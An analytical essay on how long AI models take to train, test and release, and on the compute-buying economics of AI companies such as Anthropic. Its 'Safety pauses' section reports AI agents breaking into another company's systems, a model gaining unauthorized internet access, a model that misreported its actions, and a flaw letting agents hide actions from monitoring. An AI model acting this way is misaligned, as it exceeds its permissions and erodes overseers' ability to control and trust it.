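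The data fit the reasoning behind the formula less well. If developers timed their runs to get the most computing per dollar, they should have used recent chips, but the average run used a chip that was two and a half years old and provided roughly half the computing per dollar of the best available. The formula also implies that, within a given year, longer runs should use less cost-effective hardware because their developers started sooner. The students found no such pattern, except in 2016, for which they had only four runs. Restricting the test to long or large runs didn't reveal the pattern either.

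The students also asked AI researchers how they chose run lengths. Many didn't reply or couldn't say, but some associated with the research group EleutherAI said they didn't plan around hardware and software progress because it was too hard to predict. The students concluded, with more than 95% confidence, that the formula doesn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths. They still thought the formula's limits were plausible, and suggested about six months as a rough maximum for runs before 2030.

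Two of the formula's errors make long runs look better than they are, so its limit is safer as a ceiling. The formula treats chips as worthless once the run ends, though the owner can keep using them, so it understates the case for using many chips briefly. It also leaves out what a company loses by releasing a model late.

Other errors make the ceiling less strict. New chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same hardware. Developers can also sometimes change their methods partway through a run. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, and its engineers revised it during training.

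Sevilla and colleagues expect a developer that rents a small share of a cloud provider's chips to wait as long as possible, then rent many chips for a short time. A company that reserves an entire campus for years can't do this, so its position is closer to an owner's.

Given this test, developers have little reason to train a model for longer than about nine months to a year, and there is little reason left to expect runs close to that limit. The three-month runs in the public record are better evidence of the actual training lag.

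### Post-training

Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers and continues with reinforcement learning. It took about 9 days for the first version of Olmo 3, which was finished 56 days after training began. The developers then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. This extra training used about 12% as much processor time as pre-training but lasted almost half as many days. These figures mostly cover a recipe that the developers had already worked out, so developing a new one would have taken longer.

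Reinforcement learning is slow because each step has to wait for the one before it. The model attempts a batch of tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model before the next batch. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't make a single long attempt finish sooner.

Suppose a post-training run needs 1,000 adjustments. If each batch takes ten minutes, the run lasts a week. If the tasks are projects that take the model eight hours, the same number of adjustments takes 11 months. Companies can shorten this by starting the next batch before the slowest attempts finish, or by grading parts of a project separately. Still, training models for longer projects tends to lengthen post-training.

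In reinforcement learning, generating attempts can take far more hardware than learning from them. Microsoft's largest such job for MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 processors to generate attempts and 768 to learn from them. Chips also tend to be less busy in post-training than in pre-training. For EngGPT2, they ran at 21% of their peak speed in pre-training but well below 10% in post-training.

Leading companies don't appear to have published how long post-training takes, but press reports suggest a rough figure for one OpenAI model. Reports on March 24, 2026 said OpenAI had just finished pre-training a model code-named Spud. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5, which came out on April 23. If that is right, post-training, testing and launch took little more than a month. Some observers doubt that Spud and GPT-5.5 are the same model, partly because a month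 seems too short.

GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). Companies can release models this quickly because they often improve a model they have already pre-trained. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, this has for a time brought comparable gains with a tiny fraction of the computing. A company can also release a model partway through a long reinforcement learning run and then continue training, much as the Olmo developers did. The gap between two releases may therefore be much shorter than the time needed to train either model from scratch.

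The owner of a new cluster can use the same approach to earn revenue sooner. It can extend the training of an existing model on the cluster, release the result after a month or two, and then begin a new pre-training run.

### Testing and release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and unreliable behavior, and they often let outside partners try it. OpenAI hasn't published how long this testing took for GPT-5.5, but Axios reported that some Nvidia employees tested the model for several weeks before launch. If GPT-5.5 was Spud, much of that testing must have overlapped with post-training.

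Releasing a model in stages adds only days when all goes well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on April 23 and, with additional safeguards, to software developers a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3 and, in *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access to all paying subscribers "over the coming days". The first Business and Pro customers received it a day after launch, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

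### Safety pauses

Security problems added weeks to OpenAI's schedule in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then restricted its models' use of tools and paused some training while it strengthened its defenses. On August 7 it said it would slow the release of a separate model, Astra, because of that model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

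| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Between the July incident and August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks |
| August 7 to September 3 | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Up to about four weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning on frontier models, and their internal use | 11 days |
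| October to November 17 | The next Astra release | 17 to 47 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first two pauses and acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the large run restarted and says parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by "several weeks". OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before August 7, so outsiders can't tell exactly how late Astra was.

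OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

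Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also abandoned a model after internal tests. The model hadn't been good enough at staying within its authorized limits or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Because GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, customers waited at most 47 days longer than planned, and they may have received a better model.

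Anthropic also stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both leading American start-ups therefore lost training time in the same summer.

Adding up the delays in the table would overstate the lost time, because several overlapped, they affected different models, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs during part of that period. Even a model affected by both the two-week and 11-day pauses would have lost only 25 days. That is a substantial part of a five-to-eight-month training lag, but less than 2% of the 51-month loop calculated earlier for a hypothetical site.

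Permanent safeguards could delay models as much as the pauses. OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning and actions during much of their training, and estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A 90-day reinforcement learning run would take 108 days, or 18 days longer, if all of its work were monitored and OpenAI added no chips. Every later run would be slowed by the same proportion. OpenAI can avoid the delay by assigning more chips to the run, but then it has fewer for other work.

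Further pauses are possible. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

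## Why must AI companies commit money before the revenue arrives?

AI companies have to commit money early because the compute they order today will serve the customers they have one to three years from now. If demand triples every year, a company that orders only enough for its current customers will have a ninth of the compute it needs two years later. To keep up, a company has to promise more than its current revenue could pay for, and it usually owes the money even if the customers never come. Demand is also hard to forecast. Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace of about 35x a year in the second quarter of 2026 and less than 5x in the third.

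### How large the orders have to be

Suppose a company's need for compute grows by a factor of *G* each year and new compute takes *L* years to arrive. When today's order arrives, the company will need this much:

capacity needed = capacity today × G^L

If a company's computing capacity grows 3x a year and new capacity takes two years to build, the company will need 3² = 9 times today's capacity in two years. It already runs one-ninth of that, so it must have eight times its current capacity on order or under construction.

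Now suppose the need only doubles each year. After two years the company needs four times its original capacity but has nine times, so more than half of its machines are idle. Overestimating annual growth by the same amount leaves more machines idle when the lag is longer, as the table shows in multiples of today's capacity.

| Build lag | Capacity ordered for 3x growth | Pipeline | Capacity needed at 2x growth | Share left idle |
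|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 years | 9 | 8 | 4 | 56% |
| 3 years | 27 | 26 | 8 | 70% |

A company can also underestimate demand. If it orders enough computing power for demand to double each year and demand triples instead, it can serve only four-ninths of that demand after two years.

Suppose the company spends half its revenue on compute. Two years later its compute bill is nine times as large, or 4.5 times today's revenue. If revenue has also grown ninefold, the bill still takes half of it. If revenue has grown only fourfold, the bill exceeds revenue by an eighth, not counting salaries.

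Renting computing power reduces the need to commit money early, but only a little. A company that builds its own data center pays for land, buildings and chips before they earn anything, while Anthropic, which rents nearly all its compute, pays as the compute becomes available. It usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its suppliers often have to start earlier, so they do part of the forecasting. At 3x annual growth, even this shorter wait means booking enough to reach three to five times current capacity.

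A company can't work out how much compute to order from a revenue forecast alone. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, but its compute costs were only four times as high, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The company was earning far more from each unit of compute. If it had expanded its compute in proportion to revenue, it would have bought more than three times as much as it did.

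### Amodei's case for caution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this reasoning to his own company in a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic had begun the year with a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $10 billion. Revenue had grown roughly tenfold in each of the two previous years. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

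Amodei said it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center, so he had to decide well in advance how much compute to have in 2027. If he trusted the trend, he could order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. The table shows how much of the first year's bill Anthropic's revenue would cover in the cases he mentioned.

| What happens | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of the compute bill covered |
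|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 10x a year | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Revenue falls somewhat short | $800 billion | 80% |
| Revenue grows 5x a year | $250 billion | 25% |
| The growth comes a year late | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei said that even with $800 billion in revenue, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, but that is true only if it had promised all its expected revenue to compute suppliers. If it had ordered two-thirds as much, it would owe about $667 billion a year and could survive on $800 billion. It would still fail if revenue grew only 5x or if the growth came a year late, so the argument doesn't depend on the company placing the largest order.

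Patel, the interviewer, thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's other predictions. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, meaning huge numbers of AIs that match Nobel Prize winners. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If customers were slow to use it, the company could have it do AI research or let it start its own businesses.

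Amodei replied that returns to research diminish as spending rises, so $1 trillion a year wouldn't buy much more progress than $300 billion. Patel pointed out that the difference would matter if a competitor spent the trillion. Amodei conceded that the competitor would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt first. His argument is stronger on solvency, because research can take years to earn money and the company would owe its suppliers in the meantime. Patel's objection still matters for a company that can borrow enough to pay its bills until the research earns money.

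In December 2025, Amodei described how Anthropic chooses between these risks. The company tries to buy only as much compute as it could pay for in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than nine out of ten possible outcomes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. A company that follows this rule will probably be short of compute most of the time, because demand will usually exceed the level it planned for. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that Amodei called the choice a "real dilemma" and accused unnamed rivals of taking it too lightly.

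### How a wrong forecast changes profit and research

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified example in which a company pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Each dollar spent on serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue, but the compute bill stays the same whatever the demand.

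| Compute that customers need | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | Profit of $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | Profit of $110 billion |

If customers need only $30 billion of compute, the company loses money but has more machines for training. It breaks even when they need about $33 billion, so demand can fall a third below the forecast before the company makes a loss. If customers need $70 billion, profit more than doubles, but the research budget shrinks by 40%. High profit can therefore mean that a company ordered too little compute, and it may lose customers later because it had less compute to train its next model.

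A company short of compute can protect its research by leaving some customers unserved. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, yet customers used at most 44% of its compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Over the same period, its revenue per dollar spent on serving rose from about $1.14 to $6.84. Anthropic could increase revenue 14-fold while keeping most of its compute for research and its own use. Its own accounts don't fit well with Amodei's statement that demand decides how a company divides its compute between customers and research.

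### Does a model repay its cost before its successor arrives?

In another of Amodei's examples, a company spends $1 billion training a model. A year later the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns a profit of $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model. It therefore loses $7 billion that year (4 − 1 − 10), although the model it was selling made money.

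If the second model does proportionally as well, it brings in $40 billion and costs $10 billion to run, while the company spends $100 billion training a third model, so the loss is now $70 billion. After running costs, each model earns three times what it cost to train, which is enough to fund a successor that costs up to three times as much. When the successor costs ten times as much, investors have to supply $7 of every $10 spent on training it. If training costs grew less than threefold from one model to the next, the company would turn a profit with the same return on each model.

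Amodei expects this growth to slow, because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that he thinks might grow by 10–20%. Patel objected that a company can't treat the next model as optional, because without one it would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins to rivals with better models. If Patel is right, each model has to repay its cost quickly.

In Amodei's example, the model earns $3 billion a year after running costs, so it takes four months to recover the $1 billion spent on it. Real companies don't publish accounts for each model, and these would be hard to draw up because successive versions often share the same pre-training.

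Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of whether its models together earn enough to cover the compute it uses for training, research and internal work. In the first half of 2025, it had about $23 million, or 2% of its revenue, left after serving costs, partners' fees and marketing, but it spent at least $1.2 billion on that compute. A year later, it had about $10.8 billion left after the same costs and spent at least $5.9 billion on that compute.

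By this measure, Anthropic's customers paid for its research compute up to 1.8 times over in the first half of 2026. The models on sale had probably cost less to develop than that research compute, because the company's research budget was smaller when it trained them. Its recent models therefore seem likely to have repaid their compute costs while still on sale, but its early 2025 models seem unlikely to have done so that quickly.

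Salaries and other costs still left the company with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. It also had to make up operating losses of $2.98 billion from 2024 and $8.06 billion from 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

### In 2026, demand outran Anthropic's computers

In February, Amodei said Anthropic hadn't bought enough compute to serve tenfold growth. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year, but it sped up.

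| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Annual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | Run rate only | About $10 billion |
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

Run rates Anthropic reported during the year fit this path. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites a run rate of $47 billion and, some months later, one of $65 billion, which Reuters dated to the end of July. A growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it booked over the past year. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025 but ended the year with a run rate of $9–10 billion.

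If Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year from the start of 2026, its annual pace would have been about $42 billion by mid-August, the middle of the third quarter. The actual figure was $68 billion, above even the trend that Amodei considered too dangerous to plan for. But quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.7x in a year, slightly below the 5x growth that Amodei had said would ruin a company that ordered computing power for 10x.

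Anthropic's executives realized in late 2025 that the company was running out of compute, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. The company signed dozens of contracts with large technology companies, start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners. It also bought equipment to speed up construction and looked into converting old coal plants and factories. It expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

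Even so, Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter. That was about half of its compute bill, which Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts at $10 billion. It said this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third.

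In Amodei's simplified accounts, a company with more demand than it expected makes more profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Excluding donations and pay in shares, profit rose by $300 million to $2.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). That is a small gain on $5.4 billion of additional revenue. Anthropic had no spare machines, so it paid much of that revenue to its suppliers.

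The build lag therefore held back revenue as well as its reinvestment. Customers were ready to pay, but Anthropic had booked most of its capacity a year or more earlier, when it expected fewer customers. It hasn't disclosed how much business it lost. The shortage may not explain the whole slowdown, since thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's and notes claims that customers use AI less in the summer.

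Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion at the end of September 2026. Including leases, it had committed $895.4 billion by then, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

### Why customers take time to pay

An AI company with enough compute still has to wait for customers to adopt its models. Amodei gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which an individual developer can start using at once. A large company first has to complete legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders must decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, and managers then have to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Amodei said large companies are therefore adopting Claude Code many months later than individuals and start-ups, though faster than they usually adopt new technology.

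Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when the models can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, and he argues that an AI system should be easier to bring in than a new employee. The system can read a company's documents in minutes, and a buyer who has tested one copy knows what the others will be like.

Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to the retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Total revenue grew about 13-fold, so if the company measured both figures on the same basis, roughly 70% of revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. These figures fit both Amodei's account of gradual adoption and Patel's view, which implies that customers were waiting for better models.

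Revenue isn't secure even after it starts, since customers can leave, as Kahn notes. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Those customers probably included rival developers training models on Claude's answers, a practice Anthropic is trying to stop.

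The revenue that would justify trillion-dollar orders could take much longer to arrive. Amodei thinks it might take one or two years after AI becomes what he calls a "country of geniuses" for revenue to reach trillions of dollars. He can imagine it taking five, though he doubts it. An AI system might design a new drug quickly, but someone still has to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. He finds it hard to see revenue reaching the trillions later than 2030.

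If revenue takes five years to arrive instead of one, the extra four years are longer than most build times. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on compute, expecting revenue after one year, would have to spend another $4 trillion before the revenue arrived. Sales of existing products would cover some of this, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was less than $20 billion.

### Who loses if the forecast is wrong

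Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own or will build the leased capacity, and they can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to pay. If Anthropic couldn't pay, many of the losses would fall on those companies and their lenders.

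The contracts determine how much each company must commit. The table gives the six largest amounts, using Tom's Hardware's summary of the terms and a later figure for Google.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
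| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |

Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic has about $630 billion in deals for computing capacity and can't cancel 70% of that, or about $441 billion. SpaceXAI carries more of the risk than the other suppliers because Anthropic can leave at short notice. But SpaceXAI can cancel too, so Anthropic could lose a large block of capacity when it is hardest to replace.

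The cloud companies are building on the assumption that they will have many such customers. In February, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend up to $185 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion (Fortune; SiliconANGLE). Both have large, profitable businesses outside AI and could absorb losses that would bankrupt a start-up.

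Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of the company. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Alphabet, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares when Anthropic went public in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If Anthropic's growth stalled, these suppliers would lose sales and their stakes in it would fall in value. They would also have good reason to renegotiate with Anthropic rather than let it fail.

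Lenders also carry part of the risk. Anthropic raised $63 billion in debt from banks and private credit firms shortly before its share sale, The Indian Express reports. In another arrangement, a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip supplier Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to $29 billion.

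Members of the public have shared the risk since November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading after the largest share offering in history. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The new shareholders have little say in how much compute the company orders, because one special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the vote. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders know much less about what it has promised and to whom.

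### Is the spending prudent?

Anthropic's commitments were nearly seven times its cash at the end of September, but that ratio overstates the danger because the payments run until 2045. About $70 billion was due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The share sale and private placement raised another $107 billion. The business also generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital expenditure in the first half of 2026.

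By a rough calculation, Anthropic could keep paying its compute commitments until around the end of 2030 if its growth stopped. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be $68 billion a year. Cash costs other than compute would take about $18 billion, leaving $50 billion for compute. Mint later counted $900.9 billion in total commitments, with about half due through 2030. After the first year's $70 billion, payments would therefore average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic has $239 billion in cash to cover the gap. If its revenue fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the money would run out in mid-2029.

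This leaves out interest, compute bought at short notice and $150–175 billion of deals without a fixed price, and it assumes that Anthropic raises no more money. Even so, Anthropic is far from the position in Amodei's example, where a one-year delay meant bankruptcy. He imagined ordering $1 trillion of compute a year, and Anthropic has committed to roughly an eighth of that.

Anthropic still needs a lot of growth for its commitments to pay off. It spent about 59% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. To pay $117 billion a year without raising that share, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times its recent pace. Reaching that would take about eight months at the third quarter's growth rate, but more than two and a half years at 50% a year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects any return to profit to last only a quarter or two, according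 to Hindustan Times.

The data centers themselves look like a better investment, at least at recent prices. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that new AI data centers would repay their cost quickly if owners could keep them as busy as existing ones and charge the same prices. They also warn that owners have to replace the equipment after a short time and that future demand is uncertain.

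Both favorable assumptions could fail at once if several companies ordered too much computing power. Each would try to rent out its idle machines, prices would fall, and data centers would take longer to repay their cost. A single company with too much compute could probably rent it out today, since Anthropic and others are short of it, but it might not be able to in a slump that left its competitors with idle machines too.

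## How much does a delay slow growth that feeds on itself?

If a company waits for revenue before it orders more compute, a one-year delay can cut its growth from 3x a year to about 1.8x, and a three-year delay can cut it to about 1.4x. If investors foresee the growth and pay for the orders early, the same delays needn't slow it. When demand jumps unexpectedly, money doesn't help right away, because the company has only the compute it had already ordered until new orders arrive.

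### One pass at a time

In the simplest model, a company spends everything it earns from one pass through the loop on the next pass, and it never borrows. Each unit of compute pays for *m* units after the loop time *T*, measured in years. The company completes 1/T passes a year, so its compute multiplies each year by

m^(1/T)

The table shows the result when each unit pays for three.

| Loop time | Growth per year | Compute after six years, starting from 1 |
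|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.00x | 729 |
| 18 months | 2.08x | 81 |
| 2 years | 1.73x | 27 |
| 3 years | 1.44x | 9 |

The hypothetical site described earlier had a loop time of 51 months, or 33 with a faster source of power. If each unit pays for three, those loops give growth of 1.30x and 1.49x a year. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, by Friar's figures. To match that in a single pass, each unit would have to pay for about 20 with a 33-month loop and more than 100 with a 51-month loop, so OpenAI almost certainly didn't wait for each pass to finish before adding more compute.

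The same rule limits a loop in which AI helps develop its own successors. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines *R* as the ratio of how much an improvement speeds up later research to how quickly further progress gets harder. If research moves fast enough, a small gain multiplies by nearly *R* over each development cycle, and adding researchers or compute can't push it any higher. With the half-year cycle that Burtsev assumes and an *R* of 3, the limit is 9x a year. Only a shorter cycle or a higher *R* would raise it. This limit applies to the effect of a small gain, and total capability may grow much more slowly.

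### A steady flow of revenue

Compute earns money every day, and its owner can place new orders without waiting for a pass to end. A continuous model allows for this:

K′(t) = g × K(t − τ)

Here K(t) is the compute running at time *t*, and K′(t) is the rate at which new compute starts running. The symbol τ (tau) is the delay in years, so K(t − τ) is the compute whose revenue paid for the new compute starting at time *t*. The constant *g* is how much new compute one unit of running compute pays for in a year.

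Compute eventually settles into exponential growth at a continuous rate *r*. Putting K(t) = e^(rt) into the equation gives r × e^(rt) = g × e^(r(t − τ)), which simplifies to

r × e^(rτ) = g

With no delay, *r* equals *g*. The table uses a *g* of 1.10, which triples compute every year when there is no delay. In the last column, the delays vary around the same average.

| Delay | Continuous rate *r* | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year, varying delays |
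|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 3.00x | 8 months | 3.00x |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.83x | 14 months | 1.94x |
| 2 years | 0.45 | 1.57x | 19 months | 1.70x |
| 3 years | 0.37 | 1.44x | 23 months | 1.59x |

The first year of delay slows growth the most because growth is fastest before any delay. When compute triples every year, last year's compute is only a third of today's, so it pays for far fewer new machines. As growth slows, last year's compute becomes a larger share of today's. Growth settles at 1.83x a year, where last year's compute is 55% of today's and the growth rate is 55% of *g*. A second year of delay starts from this slower growth, so it reduces it by less.

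The two models give the same result at three years by coincidence, but they differ when delays are short. In the one-pass model, growth has no upper limit as the loop time approaches zero, because every pass triples compute. In the continuous model, growth can't exceed *g*, because a machine needs time to earn enough to buy another, even if the new one arrives immediately.

The last column follows a calculation in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which examines whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth. In that model, investment gradually catches up with the amount people want to invest. Some of the money therefore takes effect almost immediately and some takes much longer. If the average delay is 1/η years, the growth rate is

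r = η × (−1 + √(1 + 4g/η)) / 2

When the delay varies and averages 1/g, growth falls to 62% of its rate without a delay. A fixed delay of 1/g cuts it to 57%. Varying delays slow growth less because the computing power that arrives early starts earning revenue sooner, which more than makes up for what arrives late.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that the effect is small enough to ignore, because other parts of the calculation are more uncertain. That is reasonable for judging whether growth could become explosive at all, but less so for forecasting dates, since cutting the growth rate to 62% of its original value makes every doubling take 62% longer.

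### Growth that investors foresee

A constant build lag doesn't slow growth if investors trust a forecast of demand and pay for every order in advance. If demand triples every year, each year's order is three times the last, so the compute that arrives also triples, whether the lag is two months or ten years.

Foresight isn't enough if the company has to pay for everything itself. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, presents a growth model based on Bambi (2008) in which output is

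q(t) = A × k(t − d)

Here *k* is capital, *d* is the time it takes to build and *A* is the output from each unit of capital. The owner plans perfectly but has only this output to divide between investment and consumption. If the owner invests all of it and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate A × k(t − d). This is the continuous equation from before, so the delay slows growth by the same amount.

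Outside money can offset the delay. In the example with *g* at 1.10, revenue is just enough to triple compute each year if orders arrive immediately. Keeping up that pace with a one-year lag and payment on ordering costs three times as much as revenue can cover, so investors must supply two-thirds of the money. With a two-year lag, they must supply eight-ninths.

This money has been available so far. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in the leading companies' compute. If so, these companies are closer to the case where investors pay early than to the case where orders wait for revenue.

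If investors want evidence before they pay, the delay that slows growth is their wait for that evidence. If they wait three years for revenue from their last investment, growth in the continuous model is 1.44x a year. If they accept test results or signed contracts after two years, growth rises to 1.57x a year, even though construction takes just as long.

### When demand doubles overnight

Now suppose a company runs 100 units of compute and has a two-year build lag. Its past orders will bring the total to 150 units in a year and 225 in two years. Today it discovers it wants twice as much compute at every date, perhaps because its newest model can do useful research. It orders more immediately, but for the next two years it will have only half of what it wants. The shortage will end after two years only if suppliers can fill the larger orders on time.

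Until then, the company can only move compute from one use to another. Newkirk and colleagues note that cloud companies that also develop AI already have to ration compute between their own work and outside customers according to its value. Suppose customers use 40 of the 100 units, experiments use 35 and training uses 25. Doubling experiments and training would take 120 units, so the company couldn't do it even by cutting off every customer. Cutting them off would also end the revenue that pays for the compute.

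A jump in customer demand can be easier to absorb than a jump in a company's own need for compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so the company could have served at least 3.7 times as much customer demand by stopping all its other work. Cutting off all its customers would have let it expand research and other internal work by at most 37%.

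Anthropic faced such a jump in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue and usage grew at an annualized pace of 80x. It had prepared for growth ranging from very little to tenfold, according to Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador puede* (2026). Growth of 80x a year is about 3x in a quarter, while tenfold growth is about 1.8x, so by the end of the quarter demand was about 1.7 times the top of Anthropic's range. The company had bought less compute than even tenfold growth required, so its shortage was probably larger than that. Infobae describes demand as eight times what the company expected, which would be true only if the pace had lasted a full year.

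In May, Anthropic arranged to take over all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceX, which also owns a competing AI developer. The data center has more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Infrastructure Crisis* (2026). The deal gave Anthropic more compute without a wait for construction, but it didn't add to the world's supply. Outbidding others for existing compute can therefore help one company respond to a surprise, but not the industry as a whole.

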